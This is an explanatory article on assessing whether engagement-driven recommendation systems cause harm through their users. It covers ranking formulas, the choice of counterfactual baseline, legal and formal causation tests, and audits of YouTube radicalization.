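# How to judge whether a recommendation system caused harm done through its users

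## Recommendation systems and the chain from ranking to harm

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for each user from a much larger pool. Recommenders fill the home page of YouTube, the "For You" feeds of TikTok and X, the main feeds of Facebook and Instagram, and the suggestions on Amazon and Netflix. Most social media recommenders have an engagement objective, meaning developers build them to raise predicted clicks, watch time, replies or similar signals.

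Since the late 2010s, journalists, researchers and bereaved families have blamed recommendation systems for political violence, self-harm and eating disorders. The companies usually reply that people choose what they watch and what they do. Both sides can be right, so these claims need more care than an ordinary claim about a defective product. Unlike a faulty brake, which injures people directly, a ranking leads to harm only through a person who watches, comes to think or feel something as a result, and perhaps acts on it.

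### How a recommender orders a feed

The large platforms share the same basic design, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). A fast first step, called candidate generation, narrows all the available posts or videos to a few hundred. A model then predicts how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each one. It bases these predictions mostly on what the user engaged with before and how people with similar records responded to similar items. The software combines the predictions into one score per item, sorts the items by score, adjusts the order for variety and shows the top of the list. The model then learns from whatever the user does next, including scrolling past an item. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half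 the videos leaves data on more than half a million videos.

X is the easiest platform to inspect. In 2023, under its old name of Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. In the notes to a later release of the code, X (2026) gives the formula as a weighted sum:

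score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The sign Σ means to add up over all the actions, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author, blocking and reporting. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. The model learns the probabilities from data, while people at the company choose the weights.

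Changing the weights alone can reorder a feed, as Facebook's ranking system shows. From 2018, Facebook scored posts by a measure called "meaningful social interactions", which counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The table below applies both reshare weights to three posts for one user, using invented probabilities. A like has a weight of 1, and the sum includes only likes and reshares.

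| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score, reshare weight 30 | Score, reshare weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 0.5% | 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 (third) | 0.30 + 0.0075 = 0.3075 (first) |
| Local news report | 15% | 1.5% | 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60 (second) | 0.15 + 0.0225 = 0.1725 (second) |
| Angry political post | 6% | 3% | 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 (first) | 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105 (third) |

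The order of the posts reverses, though they and the user are the same and nobody at the company has expressed a view about politics. Facebook's actual formula also counted comments, whose weight stayed high in 2020. Narayanan suspects that this is why the fix backfired, since divisive posts reliably draw comments.

Negative weights can matter just as much. According to Social Media Today, X's code in August 2026 gave a like 0.5 points, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. At those weights, a 10% chance of a reply adds 0.5 points to a post, and a 0.2% chance of a report removes nearly all of that. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's actions, and that the formula doesn't count what other people have already done. Many readers were therefore mistaken in thinking that one report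 cancels 468 likes.

Such figures become outdated within weeks. *X AI Algorithm Update*, by Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release, lists four changes to the weight for "not interested" between August and December 2026, which took it from −43.2 to −55.72. Reconstructing what a person saw in a particular month therefore requires the weights from that month.

Recommenders are better at predicting what groups of people will respond to than what any one person will. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Even so, recommenders can find what will hold a large audience, or match an obscure subject to the small group that cares about it. A claim that the software singled out one man and predicted what would provoke him is therefore weaker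 than a claim that it steadily supplied a certain kind of material to the kind of people who respond to it.

### Six links

Any claim that a recommender caused harm has to cover six links in the chain: the objective, the ranking, the exposure, a change in belief or state, an act, and the harm. Exposure means what the service showed a user or what the user watched, not the effect on the user. "State" covers mood, sleep, health, and who the user knows, because a recommender can introduce a person to accomplices without changing their opinions.

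Suppose a man watches months of videos about an imaginary plot by immigrants and then assaults a shopkeeper. Design documents, code and weights can establish the recommendation system's objective. To assess the ranking, an investigator needs to know how the order would have differed under another objective. The company's own logs are better evidence of this than published code, since outsiders can't confirm that the published version is the one that runs. To establish exposure, the investigator needs records of what appeared on this man's screen, what he opened and how long he stayed, because figures on what was popular that year don't show what he saw.

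The change in belief is harder to establish. Experiments that vary what people see can show whether such videos change opinions at all. For this man, an investigator would look for dated messages, searches and testimony from friends that place the change after the exposure. The harm itself is usually undisputed, but linking the act to the belief requires evidence of why he chose that target and that day, and whether the belief played any part or he acted because he was drunk and owed the shopkeeper money.

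The assault is a mediated harm because it falls on someone else through what the user does. The man is a human intermediary, a person whose own decision comes between a system's output and the harm. A direct harm falls on the user. Some direct harms involve no separate act, as when a teenager loses sleep and becomes depressed, so the chain is one link shorter. A suicide is also a direct harm, even though the user's own decision comes between the system's output and the death.

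Proving one link in the chain does not prove the next, though people often assume it does in public arguments. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared the posts in their "Following" feeds, which come from accounts they chose, with those in their "For You" feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. This is good evidence about the system's objective and what users were exposed to, and it weakens the defence that a feed merely gives people what they care about. But it is not evidence that anyone's beliefs changed. A user who replies to an infuriating post may end up more firmly opposed to the view it expresses.

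Although ranking affects what people see fairly directly, the size of a change in ranking is a poor guide to the size of the change in exposure. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction left the post's reach almost unchanged, while a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his toy model, but the general point applies beyond it.

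Each step in the chain also adds doubt. If each of the five steps between the links is 80% likely, given the steps before it, the whole chain is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵), so it is probably false even though each step is likely.

Platforms run many A/B tests, in which they give a change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. These tests work well for measuring clicks and fairly well for measuring whether people come back the next week. Slow effects are harder to measure. Facebook, for example, found that extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Narayanan argues that the method fails altogether for harm to society, because it assumes that one user's behaviour does not affect another's. Mediated harm clearly violates that assumption. The shopkeeper may be in the comparison group or have no account, and then the injury does not appear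 in the company's results.

### What "cause" means to a court and to an epidemiologist

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). Every event has many but-for causes. The videos, the man's old resentments and the shop being open might all have been necessary for the assault on the shopkeeper. So "he chose to do it" does not rebut a but-for claim, because his choice and the recommendations may both have been necessary.

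Proximate cause is the legal limit on which factual causes carry liability. Without it, liability would spread to everyone whose conduct the harm depended on. Courts usually set the limit by foreseeability, asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind. This limit excludes the shop's opening hours. Whether it also excludes the recommender is the main legal dispute over mediated harm, as it was in the lawsuits that followed the 2022 mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York.

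Another pair of terms comes from litigation over drugs and chemicals. General causation means that an exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation means that it caused a particular person's harm. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in the manual on scientific evidence that US judges consult, explains that epidemiology, which compares groups, addresses general causation. The manual's current edition, the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), likewise describes epidemiology as the study of exposed populations and of changes in how often a disease occurs among them.

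For recommenders, the distinction is between whether a feed full of extreme dieting videos can cause eating disorders and whether it caused a particular girl's. A large experiment might show that such a feed raises the average risk and still not show which of the girls who became ill would otherwise have stayed well. People infer the general claim from a single case at least as often as they make the opposite mistake. A detailed and moving account of one girl's decline can't establish that feeds cause eating disorders, because girls who are already ill may seek out dieting videos, and the recommender will then supply more.

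### Where the "rabbit hole" charge came from

The idea that recommenders radicalize people took hold between 2017 and 2019, mostly in accounts of YouTube. In February 2018 *The Guardian* published criticisms by Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations. He said that pursuing watch time favoured sensational and conspiratorial videos. A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* that YouTube led viewers to increasingly extreme versions of what they had first watched. In June 2019 the same newspaper profiled Caleb Cain, a young American who described years of immersion in far-right videos on the site. In May 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016. According to the presentation, the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist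 groups.

These accounts describe older systems, and none of them is evidence about a feed in 2026. YouTube, for example, changed its recommender in 2019. The accounts also cover different links in the chain from ranking to harm. Chaslot described the recommender's objective and its ranking. Cain described what he was exposed to and what he came to believe, but his account did not end in violence. Facebook's figure covers how people came to join the groups. It doesn't show how many would have found the same groups by searching, or what members did afterwards.

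By contrast, Reissman and Gardiner's later *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People* reports on an audit, an outside test of what a recommender shows, in which users' own preferences mattered more than the recommendations. Narayanan argues that "the algorithm pushes people into rabbit holes" and "it's just how people behave" are both incomplete descriptions of a loop in which users and the algorithm shape each other. If he is right, and the learning step described above makes this hard to deny, it is more useful to ask how much the recommender added to the harm than whether the algorithm or the user caused it.

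### The order of the questions

US courts often begin at the far end. A judge can assume that every alleged fact is true and still dismiss the case on legal grounds, for example under Section 230, the statute that bars treating online services as publishers of what others post. A dismissal of that sort settles nothing about causation. Someone who wants to know what happened does better to take the questions in the order in which the answers depend on one another:

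1. What is the recommender up against in the comparison: no recommender at all, a feed in order of time, or the same recommender with other weights?
2. What did it add to what this user saw, beyond what the user would have found anyway?
3. Can exposure of that kind change people's beliefs, health or conduct, and by how much on average?
4. Does the system score better on its own objective when users change in that way, or is the change a by-product?
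5. Did the exposure make the difference for this person, given everything else in the person's life?
6. Did the harm come from the design of the recommender, or from content that other people made and that would have done the same damage in any order?
7. If someone's own decision stands between the ranking and the injury, does the law still hold the company responsible?

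## Choosing what to compare the recommender with

When people say that a recommender caused something, they are comparing what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Often they don't state that thing. They say, for example, that a platform "amplified" a video, and Stray, Thorburn and Bengani ask "amplified relative to what?" in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (2022). At the time, draft laws in the US and the EU used the word without defining it precisely. EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) still calls the term poorly defined, although four German cases, against X, TikTok, Amazon and Meta, are relevant to how platforms decide what people see.

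Suppose the man who assaulted a shopkeeper watched 100 videos about the imaginary plot in one month. The table gives invented figures for the same month under four alternatives.

| Alternative | Videos he would have watched | What the recommender added |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations, only search, links and subscriptions | 70 | 30 |
| A chronological feed of the channels he follows | 95 | 5 |
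| The same recommender with an objective other than watch time | 40 | 60 |
| The same recommender without autoplay | 80 | 20 |

All four answers are right. The recommender added 5 videos or 60, depending on what it is compared with, so nobody can check a figure unless the alternative is named. Changing the recommender's objective makes the biggest difference here because a recommender built for something else might have drawn him towards football or cookery. With no recommendations, he would have kept going back to channels he already knew.

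### Four alternatives

Comparing the recommender with no recommendations measures everything it contributes, but it is hard to find out what people would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* that earlier studies lacked this counterfactual, which their automated accounts are meant to supply.

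A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Its great advantage is that platforms sometimes show one to real users, so researchers don't have to simulate it. When Twitter moved to a ranked timeline in 2016, it left 1% of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues later calculated the ratio between how far politicians' tweets reached in the two groups.

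A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline. Stray and colleagues point out that it rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam and can contain more borderline material than a ranked feed. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of every new item would be useless.

A chronological feed also reflects the recommender's past choices, as a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* demonstrates. In each round, 100 simulated accounts post a random number that stands for their interests. The ranking shows each user the posts closest to their own number, except that a few favoured accounts get an undeserved boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, the simulation divides the favoured accounts' exposure under the ranking by their exposure in a chronological feed. When the boost had been large in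 the past and was now small, the ratio was below one, as though the ranking were holding those accounts back. Even a very large current boost raised it barely above one. The favoured accounts had already gained followers through the earlier boost, so the chronological feed favoured them too. The man's 95 videos in a chronological feed may likewise partly reflect subscriptions that the recommender suggested to him a year earlier.

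The third alternative keeps the recommender and changes its objective. Facebook did something close to this when it cut the weight on reshares. This comparison isolates the effect of what the company chose to maximise, which is the decision critics usually object to. However, normally only the company can run the comparison, and someone must first specify the new objective.

Removing a single feature, such as autoplay or account suggestions, gives the cleanest comparison because everything else stays the same. But it can understate the recommender's role in the harm. If autoplay and the home page lead users to the same videos, removing only one changes little, so each looks harmless even if together they contribute to harm.

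### What a scientist, a regulator and a court need

A scientist who wants to measure the recommender's total effect needs to compare the recommender with no recommendations, or with a chronological feed where one makes sense. To find out which part of the system produces the effect, the scientist would remove features one at a time and then in combination.

A regulator makes rules for all users from now on, so the useful comparison is with a system the regulator could require. This is usually a recommender with a different objective, or an option to see posts in chronological order. The regulator also has to allow for people changing what they post when the ranking changes, which a small test on today's users would miss.

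A court looks back at one defendant and one injury. In a negligence case, it compares the defendant's conduct with careful conduct, not with the absence of the product. Suppose a driver doing 50 in a 30 zone hits a child. The court asks whether the child would have been hurt if the driver had been doing 30, because driving is lawful and the carelessness was in the extra speed. If courts compared the driver's conduct with staying at home instead, careful drivers would count as factual causes of every crash they were in, and the finding would not show whether carelessness made a difference.

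The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a recommender. A claimant has to name the precaution that a careful company would have taken, such as giving reshares less weight or no longer suggesting channels that its own staff had flagged, and then show what difference it would have made. This can help either side. If careful design would have cut the man's 100 videos to 40, the company cannot defend itself by showing that he would have watched 70 with no recommender. But if careful design would have cut them only to 97, the claimant can rely on only the other three.

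### Signs of a badly chosen comparison

Some faults are visible before anyone collects data:

- Nobody could have built the alternative. A recommender that never shows a harmful video to anyone is a wish, and so is a usable chronological feed of all of YouTube.
- The alternative changes several things at once. Moving an X user from "For You" to "Following" changes the order of posts and also removes accounts the user doesn't follow, so the result can't be pinned on the engagement objective.
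- The alternative already contains the effect under test, as follow lists do when the recommender helped to build them.
- The comparison depends on behaviour that real people don't show. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, set out a conflict of this kind. Automated audits that blindly followed recommendations ended up at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, while records of real users suggested that people mostly reach extreme content by other means, such as links from other websites.
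- Someone picked the measure after seeing the results. An analyst can count views, clicks or shares, and can set the threshold for "amplified" at 10% above the baseline or anywhere else. In the Twitter study, adding up a whole party's reach and looking at its politicians one by one led to seemingly different conclusions.

### When either route would have been enough

Even a well-chosen alternative can give a strange answer when two or more causes would each have been enough, a situation called overdetermination. Suppose the man subscribes to an extremist channel. His home page shows new uploads from his subscriptions and videos that the recommender predicts he will watch. One evening a new video from the channel qualifies on both grounds. It appears once on the page, and he watches it. The video would still have appeared if he hadn't subscribed or if the recommender hadn't picked it, so neither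 is a but-for cause, and by that test nothing put the video on his screen.

Lawyers have a standard fix, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. To apply it, an investigator finds a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome. If the set would not be enough without the candidate, the candidate was a cause. Here the set is "the recommender picked the video" and "he opened the home page". Opening the page would not be enough without the pick, so the pick was a cause of the video's appearing. His subscription isn't in this set, so it doesn't affect the result. Repeating the steps with the subscription in place of the pick shows that the subscription was a cause too.

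Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test never defines "sufficient". If someone drinks poisoned tea, for example, it is unclear whether the sufficient set must include the fact that nobody gave an antidote. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers by writing the causal laws as equations. A set is then sufficient if the equations give the outcome whatever values the remaining variables take.

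The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl begin with such equations. Let S be 1 if the man subscribes and R be 1 if the recommender picks the video, with 0 for "no" in each case. The video appears if either is 1:

appears = max(S, R)

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, R is a cause if the outcome depends on R in some permitted variation of the facts. If S is set to 0, the video appears when R is 1 and doesn't when R is 0, so R is a cause. By the same argument, S is also a cause. The definition restricts which variations are permitted because otherwise almost anything would count as a cause.

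Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. Then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

For the recommendation, only the subscription has to change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The subscription's degree is also 1/2. If there were a third route that was enough by itself, each of the three would have a degree of 1/3. If the video had needed both the subscription and the recommendation to appear, each would be an ordinary but-for cause with a degree of 1. Design and content are usually joint causes like these, because a ranking does no harm without content to rank.

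A degree of responsibility of one half does not mean half the damages, because the degrees are not shares of a total. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6, and the eleven degrees add up to nearly two. The degree also doesn't reflect the size of each contribution. Halpern notes that someone who controls a single vote can have a degree of one half beside an ally who controls 1,000, and calls the definition "admittedly" naive.

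Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the actor knew or should have known beforehand. Suppose the company could tell only that a user like this one had an even chance of already being subscribed. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if he was subscribed and 1 if he wasn't, so its degree of blame for the video appearing is 3/4.

Overdetermination is also easy to confuse with preemption, in which one cause produces the effect first and the other never takes effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Suppose the video had appeared both on the home page and in a subscriptions tab, and the man clicked it on the home page. The recommendation then led to that viewing, although the but-for test still fails because he would have found the video in the tab. Click logs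 can show where he clicked. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that nobody should treat a possible cause as preempted without independent evidence. On that principle, a company can't dismiss its recommendation as preempted just because the man was a subscriber.

### Where the definitions part

For the double route, the NESS test and the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions agree that each route is a cause. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) proposed a stricter version that allows other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. The man subscribed, so S stays at 1 and changing R makes no difference to the outcome. The cause is then the subscription and the recommendation together, and each is only "part of a cause". If the model's equations distinguish a video that arrived by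 both routes from one that arrived by a single route, each route is again a full cause. Halpern considers this a virtue, because adding the distinction signals that the mechanism matters to the person asking.

The tests can disagree even about a score that the app never used. Suppose the man has switched personalisation off and sees the video in a chronological feed. The ranking model had also given the video a high score, which would have put it on his screen with personalisation on. The NESS test doesn't count that score as a cause, but the standard Halpern-Pearl definition of 2005 does, because it lets us imagine personalisation switched on, in which case the score is decisive. The NESS answer is surely the better one in this case, which Beckers sets out in abstract form.

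The NESS test also has a problem: it can count both an action and its opposite as causes of the same outcome. Suppose the platform withholds the recommendation, a friend notices and emails the man the video, and he watches it. Withholding the recommendation led to the email, and the email led to the viewing, so under the NESS test the platform caused the viewing by not recommending the video. Under the same test, recommending the video would also have caused the viewing. The Halpern-Pearl definition avoids this result because the man watches the video either way. Beckers calls such a result unacceptable and adds to the NESS test the condition that the opposite choice must not have led to the same outcome along the same path or part of it. A year later Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, derived twelve new definitions by building the NESS idea into Pearl's approach,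 so a court will not find a settled formula.

Quantities raise a further problem. Halpern considers two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. Put hours of video in place of kilograms, with 100 from recommendations and 60 from subscriptions, and suppose that harm sets in at some total:

- At 120 hours, both sources are but-for causes.
- At 50 hours, either would have been enough, and each has a degree of one half under the earlier definitions.
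- At 80 hours, the recommendations are a but-for cause. Whether the subscriptions count under the earlier definitions depends on whether the recommender could have supplied a middling amount, such as 50 hours, or only all or nothing.

So the judgment about the subscriptions depends on which alternative recommenders were possible, and that again requires choosing what to compare the recommender with. The example also makes the large assumption that hours of video add up the way poison does in a river.

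### Replaying one recommendation

*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the degree of responsibility to one item in one user's list. Its recommenders generate candidates by nine retrieval routes, such as overall popularity or the tastes of similar users, and display the ten highest-ranked.

The audit begins with an "accountability contract", which specifies the disputed event, the parts of the system under question, who owns each part, the one change allowed to each (usually switching it off) and the stages to rerun afterwards. The software then replays the system under every combination of changes, 512 of them for nine routes, and searches for the smallest set of other changes that makes a given route decisive. The later stages have to be rerun because switching off a route also changes which competitors survive, so an audit that froze those stages would describe a system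 that never runs.

In one replay, the film *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th for a user, outside the top ten. One route had never nominated the film, and switching off that route alone did not bring it into the top ten. Switching off three other routes didn't either. But switching off all four lifted the film to sixth place, because the first route had been supporting its competitors. Three other changes were necessary before the first route made a difference, so its degree of responsibility for the film's absence is 1/4.

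Li and colleagues ran the audit on 258,809 user-item pairs from film-rating, beauty-product and online-shopping data. Removing one component at a time, the usual engineering check, missed between 92.55% and 99.64% of the cases in which a component was responsible for an outcome. Those cases showed up only when something else was changed too. A company's report that it switched a component off and nothing happened is therefore very little evidence that the component wasn't responsible. Changing the rules for combining the routes altered whether an item appeared in at most 2.39% of cases, but it often changed which routes were responsible for an item's absence.

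Every item that appeared had at least one responsible component, but this follows from the set-up, since switching off all the routes must eventually remove the item. Harmful exposure involves items that appeared, so finding that some component was responsible is uninformative. The useful information is which component was responsible and to what degree.

The certificate records the smallest set of changes and the two replays that differ only in the component being tested, so another party can rerun them. It covers only what the contract covers. The experiments tested retrieval routes and, in one version, the rule that divides space among them. They reran the final ranking model but did not test it, so they do not show whether an engagement objective was responsible. They also used reconstructed systems with on-off switches, and each added switch doubles the number of replays.

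The certificate also doesn't cover intent, legal liability or anything that happened after the list appeared. An auditor replaying the man's home page would get the same certificate whether the man believed the video, laughed at it or scrolled past it.

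## Measuring what the recommender adds to what people see

Outside researchers can't switch off part of YouTube's or TikTok's ranking and rerun it, so they study what appears on screen. Some run automated accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what the platform recommends to them. Others collect browsing records from volunteers or a market-research panel. Counterfactual bots combine the two approaches by copying a real person's viewing and then following recommendations according to a fixed rule.

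| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | What the platform offers an account with a known history | Whether people would choose those items |
| Browsing records | What real people watched and how they reached it | What they would have watched under another system |
| Counterfactual bots | How a person's viewing differs from blindly following recommendations | What the person would have watched with no recommender |

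Audits with fieldwork before 2025 are now history, because the companies have since changed their recommenders.

### Automated accounts that follow recommendations

The simplest audits use a viewer with no watch history. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than 2 million recommendations collected between May and July 2019. The researchers sorted 349 channels into ordinary media and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of podcasters and academics who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, the "Alt-lite" disavow white supremacy but flirt with its ideas, and the "Alt-right" are openly white nationalist. The researchers then simulated a viewer who clicks five recommendations at random, with more weight on those that YouTube showed most often.

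Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time by following recommended channels, but only about 0.05% of the time by following recommended videos. That is an 80-fold difference between two features of the same website in the same summer. The video figure is probably too high for a viewer without a watch history, because the simulation kept the viewer among the channels under study, while more than 75% of the real recommendations led elsewhere. Either figure could be much too high or too low for a viewer with a history of political videos.

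Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, built a watch history for each of 100,000 automated accounts by having it watch 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds each. Each account then opened the home page and, separately, followed a trail of 20 "up next" videos, as autoplay would. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), based on the well-known partisans followed by the Twitter users who shared it.

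The home page largely matched the accounts' training. The top recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very-left ones. But the videos hardly became more extreme along the trail. The average score moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones.

Another measure from the same trails sounds more alarming. The share of recommendations that led to channels on a list of "problematic" ones rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts were recommended at least one such channel. These figures are compatible because 20 independent recommendations with a 2% chance each give about a one-in-three chance of at least one. People can therefore defend or criticise YouTube with accurate figures from the same data. The list is also very broad, since it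 includes channels labelled "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

The team's summary changed between versions. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, the preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The journal article reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity and emphasises the problematic channels instead. Anyone who finds this research in a legal filing should check which version the filing cites.

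Because automated accounts of this kind accept every recommendation, these audits measure what the platform offers, not what people watch.

### Records of what real people watched

Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked real people through 72 million YouTube comments. Roughly 40% of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder communities, which looks like a pipeline. But of the people who had commented only on the milder communities in 2017, about 12% went on to comment on an Alt-right video, and 3% to 4% did so three times or more. Of the people who had commented only on ordinary media channels, about 5% went on to comment on an Alt-right video.

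People moved towards the Alt-right, and more often from neighbouring communities than from ordinary media. However, comments don't show what brought someone to a video. Someone who arrived through a friend, a search or a link on another site could leave the same comment as someone who followed a recommendation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives little insight into why the pathways exist.

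In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded the routes people took to "extremist" and "alternative" YouTube channels. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 US adults used a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and the recommendations beside each YouTube video. The extremist channels included that of the white supremacist David Duke. The alternative channels present discredited views as marginalised ones, and Joe Rogan's was the most prominent.

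Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. Subscribers to the channel being watched accounted for 54.7% of extremist views, and subscribers to any extremist channel accounted for 84.7%. In 46.6% of extremist views, the viewer came from outside YouTube, such as from a search engine or another social network. Outside links were less distinctive of extremist viewing than subscriptions were, because they also led to about 41% of views of ordinary channels.

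Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit hole" events, adding one condition at a time:

| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| With no further condition | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| And the channel was of a more extreme type than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| And the participant didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
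| And the participant didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last row is good evidence that YouTube was not routinely leading ordinary viewers to extremists in late 2020. The figure is a lower bound, as the researchers say, and it leaves out anyone whom an earlier recommendation had led to subscribe. Even 3.0% of people would be more than 7 million in about five months if the share held for YouTube's 250 million US users, though many of them may have watched only one such video.

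About 0.6% of participants, equivalent to about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Hostility to women, measured in a 2018 survey, strongly predicted viewing in 2020. The researchers' model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The hostility was measured before the viewing, but it may have developed after participants began using YouTube, so Chen and colleagues make no causal claim.

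### Counterfactual bots

Browsing records mix a person's own choices with the effects of recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the two by creating several simulated copies of the same viewer.

The researchers started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded from October 2021 to December 2022. From the 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 histories of 120 videos each. Only 1.12% of these belonged to the group with heavy far-right viewing, so they deliberately selected more of them than a random sample would have contained. They used 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from the far-right group, which they divided into low (35), medium (41) and high (17) consumption.

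For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three chose their next 60 by rule. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the home page.
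4. The researchers compared how partisan the videos were.

They repeated this between two and three times per history on average, because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts. The estimator is a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means the person watched more partisan material than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The average was positive under all three rules. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the person's history. An extra experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

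To measure what the gap depended on, the researchers fitted this equation:

gap at step t = α + β₁t + β₂C + β₃R + β₄F

C, R and F are the numbers of centre, right and far-right videos among the first 60. The baseline α was 0.029 for "up next", 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random home page. The partisanship scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.08, and videos scoring above 0.16 count as far right. Under the "up next" rule, each far-right video in the history added about 0.003 to the gap and each centre video subtracted about 0.001. For someone with 30 far-right and 20 centre videos, the predicted gap is 0.029 + 0.090 − 0.020 = 0.099, which is more than one standard deviation.

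The coefficient β₁ was zero, so the gap did not change as the bots went deeper. This is evidence against a steady movement towards extremes. But the equation explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so one person's result could be far from the average.

The researchers also checked whether YouTube starts recommending many more partisan videos after someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. After such bursts, people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations did. The bursts seem to have marked a change in what people wanted, and the recommender did not respond by suddenly supplying more of these videos.

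A further experiment measured how long a past preference affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to copying a centrist. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. Copying the far-right viewer for 120 videos instead of 30 made no difference to the sidebar but slowed the change on the home page. This weakens the claim that the sidebar keeps pulling people back after they lose interest, though the change in recommendations doesn't help someone who never switches.

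The experiments took place in early 2023, used only desktop histories, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They also gave every video on a channel the same score.

A more serious problem is that Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the control as the user's own preference, although Nielsen recorded people using ordinary YouTube, with recommendations on the screen. Suppose the man who assaulted a shopkeeper saw 15 videos each time he opened the home page, one of them about the imaginary plot, and always chose that one. A bot picking at random would choose it one time in 15. The bot's viewing would look much more moderate than his, and the estimator would attribute the whole difference to his preference, even though he might never have found those videos without the home page.

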